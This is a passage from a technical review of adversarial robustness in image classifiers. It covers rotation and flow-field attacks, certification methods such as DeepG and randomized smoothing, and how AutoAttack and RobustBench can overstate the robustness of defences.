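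Interpolation probably also helps explain this. In a CIFAR-10 image, a pixel 16 positions from the centre moves by one pixel for every 3.6 degrees of rotation, and by about eight pixels over 30 degrees. Its value is interpolated from four neighbouring pixels in the original image, and that group of four changes several times over the rotation. The slope of the interpolated value can change abruptly each time, so the gradient at one angle is a poor guide to the loss ten degrees away.

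Gradients help more against some networks than others. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against small pixel changes, accuracy was 58.33% under one random transformation and 33.24% under the gradient-based search, so the gradient steps did help. But picking the worst of 10 random transformations lowered accuracy to 19.38%, and grid search lowered it to 6.02%.

### Was the comparison fair?

Restarts matter more when a search often stops at low peaks in the loss, and the gradient-based search seems to have had none. Engstrom and colleagues describe a single random start. Their released CIFAR-10 code, MadryLab's *Adversarial rotations and translations for CIFAR10*, has settings for random tries and a grid in the spatial attack but no gradient-based option, so the settings don't show whether that search used restarts. If the search had ten random starts and counted the starting points as candidate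 attacks, it would include a worst-of-10 attack and do at least as well as that attack.

Restarting the gradient-based search would not have matched the grid on CIFAR-10 or MNIST with a similar number of passes. The grid uses at most 775 passes per image, and two gradient runs use 800. On CIFAR-10, one run left 37.31% of the images misclassified, so two similar runs could leave at most 74.62% misclassified, even if they fooled entirely different images. Accuracy would still be at least 25.38%, compared with 2.80% for the grid. The same calculation for MNIST gives at least 59.68%, compared with 26.02%. On ImageNet it gives at least 26.24%, which is below the grid's 31.42%, so the bound doesn't show which search would do better there.

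The comparison has another flaw, visible in the results for an ImageNet network trained with random rotations and shifts. The network's accuracy was 65.96% on unchanged images and 66.05% after the gradient-based attack. A correctly scored attack cannot raise accuracy, because leaving the image unchanged is a permitted transformation, so any image the network already misclassifies should count as an error. The evaluation probably scored only the final transformation. This network is slightly more accurate on transformed images than on unchanged ones, with 68.60% accuracy under one random transformation, so the attack corrected some of its mistakes while causing others.

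The remedy is to count an image as broken if the model misclassifies the original image, the random start, or the result of any step. Grid search already checks the original image, because it is the grid's middle point. Worst-of-k checks it only if the evaluator adds it to the random tries.

Gradients may be most useful here for refining a grid search. An attack could take a few gradient steps from the grid points with the highest loss to reach transformations between grid points. If it also counted the grid search's successes, the measured accuracy could not be higher than with grid search alone.

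### Training and voting

The obvious defence is to rotate and shift the training images at random. Engstrom and colleagues also tried worst-of-10 training, which trains the network on whichever of ten random transformations of each image has the highest loss. This takes about six times as long as ordinary training, because each image needs ten forward passes and one backward pass rather than one of each. Running a grid search for every training image would have taken hundreds of times as long as ordinary training.

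They also tested voting, which needs no change in training. The classifier makes several copies of the input image, each randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5%, then classifies them and returns the most common answer.

| Training within 30 degrees | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.62% | 2.80% | 75.96% | 31.42% |
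| Random transformations | 90.02% | 58.90% | 65.96% | 32.90% |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.34% | 69.17% | 76.14% | 52.76% |
| Worst-of-10, with voting | 93.38% | 77.33% | 74.92% | 56.45% |

Random transformations helped greatly on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet they raised accuracy under grid search by only 1.5 points, while clean accuracy fell by 10 points. Worst-of-10 training raised ImageNet accuracy under grid search by 21 points without reducing clean accuracy. On MNIST, random transformations alone raised accuracy under grid search from 26.02% to 95.79%, which left little for the other methods to improve.

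Training on a wider range than the attack is allowed can help further. A CIFAR-10 network given worst-of-10 training with rotations up to 40 degrees and translations up to 4 pixels reached 71.15% accuracy under grid search, or 81.52% with voting. This was the best CIFAR-10 result. On ImageNet, the wider range slightly lowered accuracy under grid search.

Voting depends on a network that already handles rotated images. With standard networks, voting reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.62% to 80.37% and accuracy under grid search on MNIST from 26.02% to 18.80%. Voting also makes the classifier's predictions random. If each of the 775 grid points gets a fresh set of random copies, one unlucky vote is enough to count the image as a failure, so the scores with voting may be too low.

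### Black corners and lost content

Lost image content is not the main reason rotation and translation attacks succeed. A rotation leaves empty corners, and a shift can push part of the object out of the picture, so Engstrom and colleagues tested whether these effects caused the errors. They placed the images on a larger black canvas, so that no content was lost, and trained networks on them. Grid search still reduced accuracy from 91.81% to 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.60% to 15.38% on ImageNet.

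How the attack fills the empty areas affects the result. A CIFAR-10 network trained on random transformations with black corners kept 59.87% accuracy under a grid attack with black corners, but 40.55% when the attack filled the corners with a mirror image of the picture. A network trained with both kinds of filling kept 56.95% and 52.60%, respectively. A threat model for rotations should therefore specify the filling as well as the angles and distances.

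The published figures are less exact than their two decimal places suggest. The standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under grid search with black corners is 8.08% in the padding experiments but 2.80% in the main results, for what should be the same test.

### Between the grid points

Grid search can miss a harmful transformation that lies between grid points. The ImageNet grid is especially coarse when measured in pixels. Its shifts are 12 pixels apart, and a 2-degree rotation step moves a pixel near the image's edge by about 5 pixels. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding distances are 1.5 pixels and about half a pixel.

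The workshop paper used a finer grid on MNIST, with shifts one pixel apart and 100 angles, for a total of 4,900 transformations. Searching this grid reduced a normally trained network's accuracy from 99.17% to 0.01%, while 200 gradient steps reduced it only to 63.78%. The coarser grid in the later paper left its standard MNIST network with 26.02% accuracy. The two papers used different networks, so the grid spacing may account for only part of this difference.

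A regular grid can also miss a model's weakness if the model is built to handle exactly the shifts on that grid. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tests networks on two grids of 169 shifts, one with whole-pixel steps and the other with half-pixel steps. Whatever moves off one side of the image reappears on the opposite side. One type of network, APS, is built so that whole-pixel shifts do not affect its answer. It kept its accuracy on the whole-pixel grid but lost some on the half-pixel grid, because its answer can still change when the image moves by half a pixel.

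A search can also adjust its spacing as it runs. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes GeoRobust, a black-box program that treats the permitted settings as a box. It measures the correct class's lead over the next-best class at the centre of the box, divides the box into thirds, and measures the lead at the new centres. It then keeps dividing the boxes that seem most likely to contain a lower lead, either because the lead at the centre is already low or because the box is still large. This puts more queries near promising settings while still searching the rest of the range.

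Wang and colleagues tested an ImageNet network with 74% clean accuracy against combined rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and scaling of up to 10%. GeoRobust and a large grid search both reduced accuracy to 46%, and random sampling reduced it to 49%. For shifts alone, GeoRobust reduced accuracy to 57% and grid search to 59%. GeoRobust took about 4.5 seconds per image with four parameters. With the same limits, it reduced the accuracy of each of 18 ImageNet networks by at least 20 points. The most robust, a large BEiT model, fell from 85.6% to 65.6%.

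The number of settings also matters for GeoRobust. If the lead changes at a limited rate, GeoRobust's error after $T$ rounds is at most proportional to $(T+1)^{-1/n}$, where $n$ is the number of settings. Halving this bound takes about 8 times as many rounds with three settings, but about $2^{3072}$ times as many with the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image.

GeoRobust also reports a "verified" accuracy, but this is an estimate, not a proof. It assumes that the lead never changes faster than the steepest slope between points the program has already tried, so a steeper slope elsewhere would invalidate the result.

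### Certificates that cover every angle

A certificate must cover the infinitely many angles between any two grid points. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) does this with DeepG. For each pixel, DeepG finds two straight lines, one that stays below the pixel's value as the angle changes and one that stays above it.

As an example, they track one pixel of an MNIST digit as the image rotates by an angle $\phi$ from 0 to 45 degrees (0 to 0.785 radians).

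1. DeepG samples a few angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the pixel's value is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44.
2. It finds the line that lies as close as possible below these five points, which is $1.07 - 0.90\phi$. The line may still be too high at angles between the samples.
3. It calculates how far the pixel's value could fall below the line. A limit on how fast the value can change with the angle gives a worst case for each interval. DeepG keeps splitting the interval with the largest possible violation until the answer is precise enough. In this case, the violation is at most 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02.
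4. It lowers the line by the sum of these two numbers, 0.10. The new line, $0.97 - 0.90\phi$, lies below the pixel's value at every angle.

The upper line comes from the same procedure. DeepG then passes the lines for all the pixels to a verifier, which tries to prove that the network correctly classifies every image between them. These images include every rotated image but also many that no rotation produces, so the proof can fail even when the network classifies every rotated image correctly. Simple intervals, like those in interval bound propagation, would include far more of these extra images because they ignore how each pixel depends on the angle.

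Balunović and colleagues tested up to 100 images per dataset, leaving out those the network already misclassified. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, DeepG certified 87.8% of the remaining images, and an attack with 100 random tries fooled the network on 10.8%. The other 1.4%, a single image, was neither certified nor successfully attacked. Intervals alone certified only 28.4%. For MNIST shifts of up to 2 pixels in each direction, DeepG certified 77.0% and the attack succeeded on 1.0%, leaving 22% undecided.

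Splitting the range of angles into smaller pieces and proving each one separately makes a certificate tighter but takes longer. The newest version, Super-DeepG, replaces DeepG's slow step-by-step calculations with formulas that a graphics card can apply to all pixels at once. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues compared the two programs on 100 images per dataset in *Certified geometric robustness* (2026).

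| Network and range | Size of each piece | Clean | Certified by both | DeepG, per image | Super-DeepG, per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 degrees either way | 6 degrees | 98% | 86% | 48 s | 1.1 s |
| MNIST, 30 degrees either way | 1 degree | 98% | 98% | 211 s | 0.40 s |
| CIFAR-10, 10 degrees either way | 1 degree | 74% | 65% | 2,390 s | 7.6 s |

In the middle row, the certified accuracy equals the clean accuracy, so the network's robust accuracy on these 100 images is exactly 98% for rotations within 30 degrees. Part of the speed-up comes from hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor and Super-DeepG on a graphics card. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, on a network with no special training for rotations.

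Training can also make the proofs easier. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) built a verifier fast enough to use during training, at 60 to 42,600 times the speed of earlier ones. The verifier works best on networks trained with it. Cohen and colleagues found that on an MNIST network trained this way, it certified 94.2% of images for rotations of up to 30 degrees, in 0.002 seconds each. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table above, which was not trained this way, it never certified more than 23%, compared with Super-DeepG's 65%.

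Transformation-specific smoothing, the method of Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, works on larger networks because it needs only their outputs. It changes the classifier itself. For rotations, the new classifier adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the image and chooses the class with the highest average probability. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the leading class has probability at least $p_A$, and every other class has at most $p_B$. The answer then stays the same for every image within an l_2 distance of

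$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma$ = 0.25, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, $R$ is about 0.32.

To certify a range of angles, the method rotates the image to many sampled angles and calculates $R$ at each. It also calculates the largest $\ell_2$ distance between the image at any angle in the range and the nearest sampled image. If this distance is smaller than the smallest $R$, the certificate covers every angle in the range. The distance calculation uses a second, finer set of angles, but this takes little time because it rotates the image without running the classifier.

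The classifier's probabilities take far more computation to estimate. One angle typically needs 10,000 noisy copies or more, so a CIFAR-10 image with 556 sampled angles could need over five million forward passes. Li and colleagues reduce this by sampling each angle only until they have enough evidence. On ImageNet, they certified 30.4% accuracy for rotations of up to 30 degrees. For the same range on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues list 63.6% certified accuracy for this method and 69.4% accuracy under attack. Unlike DeepG's proofs, these guarantees apply to the smoothed classifier instead of the original network, and they hold only with high probability because they rely on random samples.

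Most of these certificates cover rotation alone or shifts alone, while Engstrom and colleagues' attack combines them. Balunović and colleagues certified combinations, but over much smaller ranges, such as rotations of up to 2 degrees with a slight shear. The number of proofs grows quickly with each added parameter. On MNIST, Cohen and colleagues used intervals of 1 degree for rotations and 0.2 pixels for shifts. At that spacing, covering the full range of 30 degrees and 3 pixels either way would need 60 × 30 × 30 = 54,000 separate proofs for each image, compared with 60 for rotation alone.

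## How do attacks that move each pixel separately work?

A translation moves every pixel of an image by the same distance in the same direction. A flow-field attack gives each pixel its own small displacement, so it can bend one stroke of a handwritten digit and leave the rest in place. Papers state the limits of both attacks in pixels, but the two search very different sets of images. A translation has two settings, while a flow field has two for every pixel, or 2,048 on a CIFAR-10 image. A flow field can reproduce any rotation if its limit is large enough, but a 30-degree turn moves the outer pixels of a CIFAR-10 image by about 8 pixels, well over the 1.6 that one published limit for flow fields allows on that dataset.

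### Where a new pixel value comes from

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, introduced a flow-field attack called stAdv. (They are not the Xiao and colleagues who designed k-winners-take-all.) For each pixel $i$ of the new image, stAdv chooses a horizontal and a vertical displacement, $(\Delta u^{(i)}, \Delta v^{(i)})$. These point to the place $(u^{(i)}, v^{(i)})$ in the original image from which the new pixel takes its value. That place usually lies between pixels, so the attack uses bilinear interpolation, as rotation attacks do:

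$$x_{\text{adv}}^{(i)} = \sum_{q} x^{(q)}\left(1 - |u^{(i)} - u^{(q)}|\right)\left(1 - |v^{(i)} - v^{(q)}|\right),$$

where $q$ runs over the four pixels around that place. Suppose the new pixel at (10, 5) has displacements of 0.3 and −0.4. It then takes its value from the point (10.3, 4.6).

| Original pixel | Value (0 to 255) | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 5) | 100 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 42.0 |
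| (11, 5) | 200 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 36.0 |
| (10, 4) | 120 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 33.6 |
| (11, 4) | 220 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 26.4 |
| New value | | 1.00 | 138.0 |

A displacement of half a pixel raises the value at (10, 5) from 100 to 138. This change of 38 steps is nearly five times the 8 steps that an 8/255 limit allows. If all four original pixels had the value 100, the new value would also be 100. Flow fields therefore change pixel values most at edges, and the flows that Xiao and colleagues plotted were usually largest there.

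The attacker can also use the formula to compute a gradient. In the example, moving the source point a tenth of a pixel to the right raises the new value by 10 steps. Multiplying this slope by the classifier's gradient for the pixel gives how the displacement affects the loss, and one backward pass computes this for all 2,048 displacements.

### A penalty for uneven movement

StAdv looks for the flow field $f$ that minimises

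$$\max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\ 0\right) + \tau \sum_{p} \sum_{q \in N(p)} \sqrt{(\Delta u^{(p)} - \Delta u^{(q)})^2 + (\Delta v^{(p)} - \Delta v^{(q)})^2}.$$

The term before the plus sign measures how far the highest score among the other classes exceeds the score of the target class $t$. It falls to zero once the classifier predicts $t$. The term after the plus sign is a smoothness penalty, which compares each pixel's displacement with those of its neighbours $N(p)$. Its weight $\tau$ was 0.05 in the main experiments. The optimiser is L-BFGS, which uses recent gradients to estimate the curvature of the objective. It shortens any step that doesn't reduce the objective enough.

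If one pixel moves by one position while its four neighbours stay still, the penalty is 8, because the sum counts each of the four pairs twice. This adds 0.4 to the objective. Shifting the whole image adds nothing, however far it moves, because the penalty depends only on differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels.

The effect of the penalty also depends on the scale of the model's logits. If the logits are ten times as large, so is the classification term, and the attack will use a rougher flow if that helps fool the model. The same $\tau$ therefore restricts the flow more for some classifiers than for others.

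### ADef: repeated linear steps

ADef, which Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, developed independently, looks for a small deformation directly. It adapts DeepFool, the pixel attack that also inspired FAB. Let $g(\tau)$ be the target class's lead over the correct class after a deformation $\tau$, which here stands for the field of displacements and not for a penalty weight. Like FAB, ADef replaces this lead with a linear approximation around the current image. It then solves

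$$g(0) + \sum_{s,t} D(s,t) \cdot \tau(s,t) = 0, \qquad \tau = -\frac{g(0)}{\sum_{s,t} |D(s,t)|^2}\, D.$$

$D(s,t)$ is the rate at which the lead changes as the pixel at $(s,t)$ moves. Of the many deformations that satisfy the equation, ADef uses the one with the smallest sum of squared displacements. For example, suppose the correct class leads by 2 and only two displacements matter, with rates of 3 and 4. ADef sets them to 0.24 and 0.32, which changes the lead by 0.72 + 1.28 = 2, enough to cancel the correct class's advantage.

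ADef then smooths the field with a Gaussian filter and rescales it so that it still solves the equation. It deforms the image with this field and repeats the calculation on the result until the classifier misclassifies it. If several target classes are allowed, each step uses the class that needs the smallest deformation.

After the search, Alaifari and colleagues add up the fields from all the steps and count the attack as a success only if the longest displacement is at most 3 pixels. Unlike stAdv's penalty, this limit rules out shifting the whole image by 5 pixels but allows neighbouring pixels to move in opposite directions. The filter keeps the displacements smooth instead.

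ADef's search doesn't minimise the largest distance that any pixel moves, which is what the limit restricts. In the example, moving both pixels by 2/7, or about 0.29, would also close the gap, and this is less than the search's maximum of 0.32. ADef can therefore miss adversarial examples within its limit even when the linear approximation is exact.

### Results on normally trained networks

In 2018, both attacks fooled networks on nearly every image. stAdv succeeded on at least 99.95% of images against three MNIST networks with about 99% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 99.56% of images against a small ResNet and 98.84% against a much larger one.

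ADef caused two MNIST networks to misclassify more than 99.5% of the images they had originally classified correctly. On ImageNet, its success rate was 98.94% against Inception-v3 and 99.78% against ResNet-101, which leaves robust accuracies of about 0.8% and 0.2%. It typically needed about four steps. On Inception-v3, the longest displacement in a successful attack averaged 0.60 pixels, but the largest change in any pixel value averaged 0.20, more than six times the 8/255 limit.

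Stronger smoothing made ADef less successful on Inception-v3, with the 3-pixel limit unchanged.

| Filter width (standard deviation, pixels) | Images fooled | Average longest displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no smoothing) | 99.12% | 0.53 pixels |
| 1 | 98.94% | 0.60 pixels |
| 2 | 95.91% | 0.77 pixels |
| 4 | 86.66% | 0.96 pixels |
| 8 | 67.54% | 1.17 pixels |

Xiao and colleagues tested whether people could pick out stAdv's images. They showed online workers an original photograph and its adversarial version side by side for two seconds, then asked which looked more realistic. The workers chose the adversarial version in 47.01% of 2,740 answers from 93 people, close to the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the two apart. The study used 600 ImageNet-style photographs, 299 pixels wide. Flows were much smaller on these than on MNIST or CIFAR-10, so the result doesn't show that changes to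 small images are equally hard to see.

### Why gradients work here

Gradients gave Engstrom and colleagues little help with rotations and shifts, but they work well on flow fields. This is probably because a search over thousands of displacements, like one over pixel values, gets stuck less often than a search over three settings. Grid search is infeasible for flow fields because three choices for each of 2,048 displacements would give $3^{2048}$ combinations.

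The size of the movements probably matters too. ADef's successful changes to ImageNet photographs mostly move pixels by less than the width of one pixel. Unlike in a large rotation, a new pixel therefore often draws on the same few original pixels throughout the search, so its slope stays informative.

These explanations are inferences. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj et al., 2019) comes closest to testing them. It used PGD for both kinds of attack on one CIFAR-10 network with 92.4% clean accuracy. Rotations of up to 7.5 degrees combined with shifts of up to 3.2 pixels reduced accuracy to 56.02%, while flow fields of up to 1.6 pixels reduced it to 1.75%. But the two attacks search different sets of images, and there may be fewer harmful rotations to find. A proper test would vary the number of independent displacements while keeping their maximum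 size the same.

Flow fields can still be harder to optimise than pixel values. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) therefore used 30 steps instead of 10 when training networks against its warping attack.

### Networks trained against pixel changes

Xiao and colleagues also tested networks adversarially trained with PGD, at l_infinity limits of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The table compares stAdv with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which changes pixel values.

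| PGD-trained network | Fooled by pixel attack | Fooled by stAdv |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, network A | 2.96% | 48.38% |
| MNIST, network B | 3.0% | 49.82% |
| MNIST, network C | 0.98% | 28.13% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 21.4% | 49.19% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet-34 | 13.9% | 31.6% |

StAdv did far more damage on every network, and the last column may understate that damage, because the paper doesn't make clear whether the attack was run afresh on each trained network or reused examples made on the undefended ones. The difference was large in another experiment, where averaging each pixel with its neighbours restored the correct class for 45% to 50% of stAdv's existing CIFAR-10 examples. When Xiao and colleagues included the averaging in the attacked network and ran stAdv again, its success rate returned to nearly 100%.

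PGD training looked more effective against ADef, which fooled only 6.67% of images on one PGD-trained MNIST network and 20.35% on another. The second network has the same architecture as network C in the table, where stAdv's figure is 28.13%. The difference doesn't show that stAdv is the stronger attack, because the networks were trained separately and only ADef had a maximum displacement.

Oddly, networks trained on ADef's own examples resisted it less well, and it fooled them on 54.16% and 45.07% of images. ADef stops as soon as an image crosses the decision boundary, so its examples may be too mild to train on. Jordan and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where, with flow fields of up to 1.6 pixels, a network trained on flow attacks kept 23.90% accuracy, compared with 14.02% for one trained on pixel changes.

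### Fixing the limit

Robust accuracy depends on a set of permitted images, and a smoothness penalty doesn't define one. Without a limit, a flow field can take each pixel's value from anywhere in the picture and redraw a 0 as a 1, so a classifier's failure against such an attack doesn't measure its robustness. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* reports success rates that depend on how the optimiser balances fooling the model against keeping the flow smooth. *Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) similarly objects that stAdv doesn't directly constrain the amount of deformation, and proposes an explicit budget.

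Jordan and colleagues modified stAdv to clip horizontal and vertical displacements to at most 1.6 pixels after each gradient step. They also kept the smoothness penalty, which may stop the search from using all the displacements the limit allows. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) replaces the penalty with a limit on the norm of the flow. Its experiments suggest that this loses little smoothness, because stAdv tends to rearrange pixels within small regions whatever the weight of the penalty.

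Kang and colleagues built the limit into ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of attacks that a model's developers are not supposed to train against. Its Elastic attack starts with a rough field of displacements, each at most epsilon horizontally and vertically. It smooths this field with a Gaussian filter about 3 pixels wide, for images 224 pixels wide, and uses the result to warp the image. The filter leaves displacements that are similar to their neighbours almost unchanged, but shrinks random ones to about a tenth of their size. An epsilon of 16 therefore lets a broad region move 16 pixels but doesn't allow a sharp local tear of that size.

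| Attack | What the limit applies to | Value |
|---|---|---|
| stAdv, Xiao and colleagues | no limit, only a penalty | weight 0.05 |
| ADef | length of each displacement | 3 pixels |
| stAdv, Jordan and colleagues | horizontal and vertical parts separately | 1.6 pixels |
| Elastic, ImageNet-100 | the same parts, before smoothing | six sizes, 0.25 to 16 |

The same limit in pixels allows a larger relative movement in a smaller image. Three pixels are 11% of the width of an MNIST image but 1% of the width of a 299-pixel photograph. Limits also depend on how movement is measured. If horizontal and vertical movement are each limited to 1.6 pixels, a pixel can still move up to 2.26 pixels diagonally.

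Whether a model appears robust can depend on the size limit set for the attack. Jordan and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network with a combination of flow fields and pixel changes of up to 8/255. Raising the flow limit from 0 to 0.4 and then 1.6 pixels lowered accuracy from 36.09% to 22.81% and then 9.74%. Kang and colleagues found that a network trained against l_2 changes seemed to resist the Elastic attack at small distortion sizes but failed at large ones.

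ImageNet-UA therefore tests six sizes of each attack. On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, its score for one attack is

$$\text{UAR} = 100 \times \frac{\text{sum of the model's accuracies at the six sizes}}{\text{sum of the reference accuracies at the same sizes}}.$$

The reference accuracy is the best that Kang and colleagues achieved by training against the same attack. For Elastic, it falls from 85.9% at the smallest size to 22.5% at the largest, and the six values add up to 402.3. A model with accuracies of 80%, 70%, 30%, 10%, 2% and 0% would score 100 × 192/402.3, or about 48. The scale makes attacks of different strengths easier to compare, but the same score can come from moderate accuracy at every size or from high accuracy at small sizes and zero accuracy at large ones.

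Another approach is to base the limit on how the change looks. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, asked online workers about seven kinds of change, including spatial ones, at several sizes. The answers agreed well with LPIPS, a distance that compares a neural network's internal responses to two images. Evaluators can use these results to set limits for warping and pixel changes so that both are about equally visible.

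### Robust models in 2025

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) reports that training against pixel changes still gave little protection against stAdv. The table shows accuracies for a CIFAR-10 WideResNet. "Trained attack" means the kind of pixel change used in training, with a limit of 0.5 for l_2 and 8/255 for l_infinity.

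| Training | Clean | Trained attack | stAdv | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_2 | 91.08% | 70.02% | 0.79% | 45.13% |
| l_2, with a penalty on adversarial logit changes | 89.57% | 70.29% | 17.44% | 48.80% |
| l_infinity | 85.53% | 50.98% | 6.34% | 51.00% |
| l_infinity, with a penalty on logit changes from random noise | 78.04% | 40.59% | 42.25% | 49.21% |

Both stAdv and Elastic warp the image, but the l_infinity network appears to have almost no robustness to stAdv, while it keeps half its accuracy under Elastic. Elastic's smoothing and different limit may explain the difference, so calling a network "robust to warping" means little without naming the attack and its limit. These networks are also less robust than the best on public leaderboards, some of which keep more than 70% accuracy at 8/255, so the results may not apply to those.

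Dai and colleagues give the stAdv limit as 0.05, without a unit, and attribute it to Xiao and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues' 2018 paper uses 0.05 as the weight of the smoothness penalty and sets no limit. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 0.05 allows shifts of up to 1.6 pixels if it is a fraction of the image's width, but only 0.8 pixels if positions run from −1 to 1 across the image, as in some warping software.

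The low stAdv scores are convincing for whatever limit the attack used, but the higher ones are less certain because Dai and colleagues ran stAdv for 20 steps, compared with at least 100 in Jordan and colleagues' tests. A longer search might reduce the 42.25% score considerably. Further training of an l_2 network on stAdv examples raised its accuracy under that attack from 2.08% to 54.5%, but lowered its accuracy under l_2 changes from 69.7% to 45.45%.

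## When does AutoAttack report robustness that is not there?

AutoAttack overstates robustness when a defence stops the four attacks from finding adversarial examples that still exist. The attacks run the same way on every model, so they are not adapted to what an evaluator knows about a particular defence. The defence's designer, however, knows in advance how AutoAttack will run.

Carlini, in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, compares this situation to a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. When an attacker learns to undo one shift, the defender switches to another. After all 26 shifts, the defender can move on to other rearrangements of the alphabet, of which there are 26!, or about $4 \times 10^{26}$. Each switch stops the previous attack without making the cipher secure. Carlini adds that, of more than 200 papers on defences, well over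 half already describe one that works against existing attacks, so another such result is not an advance.

A defence that is not robust can pass a fixed test even if its developer did not intend to deceive anyone. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest AutoAttack score. Nine have a true robust accuracy of 50% and score 51%. The tenth has a true robust accuracy of 30%, but a quirk in its gradients raises its score to 60%, so the developer keeps the worst model. A coding detail can also make a defence look more robust than it is. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence that passed its output through the function $\log(\exp(y))$. In exact arithmetic this returns $y$, but on a computer it made the gradients unstable. Removing the function was enough to break the defence.

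### RobustBench's rules and AutoAttack's checks

RobustBench deals with part of this problem by excluding models on which AutoAttack is unreliable. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, set three conditions for entry:

- The model's gradients with respect to the image must in general not be zero. Otherwise the evaluator needs an attack without gradients, which is usually weaker, or a replacement gradient designed for that model.
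- The model must always give the same output for the same image. Randomness makes gradient estimates noisy, and even the definition of robust accuracy becomes less clear when the answer varies.
- The model must not run an optimisation while it classifies an image. Computing gradients through such a loop is difficult or very expensive.

A new entry also needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model, so that the organisers can run AutoAttack themselves. They may temporarily list a model without a copy, but they mark its score as unverified. If an outside attack lowers a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack did, a separate column shows the lowest accuracy found in any evaluation. This figure is the better estimate because it is the tightest available upper bound on robust accuracy. In Pan and colleagues' 2025 tests, the top CIFAR-10 entry kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

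AutoAttack's code warns users about some unsuitable models. The automatic checks were added in September 2021, according to documentation reproduced on Ecosyste.ms. The *RobustBench* paper describes warnings for models that violate the three entry conditions and another for when Square Attack succeeds unexpectedly.

| What triggers the warning | What may be wrong |
|---|---|
| The gradient with respect to the image is zero. | APGD and FAB have no direction to follow. |
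| The output for one image varies between runs. | One gradient or one answer may not represent the model. |
| The model runs an optimisation during classification. | Gradients may be missing, wrong or too expensive to compute. |
| Square lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks. | The gradient-based attacks probably missed many adversarial examples. |

The 0.2-point threshold corresponds to 20 of 10,000 test images. The organisers added this check because of the k-winners-take-all network, whose designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, but more than 10 points of the reduction came from Square. When the organisers gave Square 30 random restarts instead of one run, accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack had exposed most of the overestimate but not all of it, as the warning indicated.

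The Square check gives no warning of false robustness when a defence stops both the gradient-based attacks and Square, because the difference between their results stays small. An evaluator who leaves out Square to save time also loses the check.

The entry conditions exclude whole families of defences that might work. The organisers acknowledge this possible bias and say they will relax the conditions if reliable standard tests become available. People who develop such defences often run AutoAttack themselves and compare the result with the leaderboard, even though the leaderboard would not have accepted their model.

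### Models that optimise at test time

Some defences adapt to each image by adjusting the image before classifying it, or by adjusting the model's parameters or internal activations. Croce, Gowal and colleagues attacked nine of these defences on CIFAR-10 in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022). The limit on perturbations was 8/255, except for Chen's defence, where it was 2/255. The table also gives the robust accuracy of each defence's underlying model without adaptation, which shows whether the adaptation helps.

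| Defence | Reported | Corrected | Ordinary model inside | Classification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2 times |
| Chen | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59 times |
| Wu | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46 times |
| Alfarra | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times |
| Shi | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518 times |
| Qian | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4 times |
| Hwang | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40 times |
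| Mao | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 times |
| Yoon | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176 times |

All nine papers overestimated robustness, by 4.7 to 52.5 points. Four defences made their underlying models less robust, Alfarra's made no difference, and only Yoon's raised robust accuracy by more than 6 points.

Kang's defence, SODEF, shows how AutoAttack can mislead even when its code works as intended. SODEF passes the internal features of an adversarially trained classifier through a neural ODE, a layer that computes its output by following a differential equation step by step. Its designers chose an equation with stable end points, so that slightly different inputs should end up close together. They ran AutoAttack on SODEF directly and also tested SODEF on adversarial examples they had made against the original classifier.

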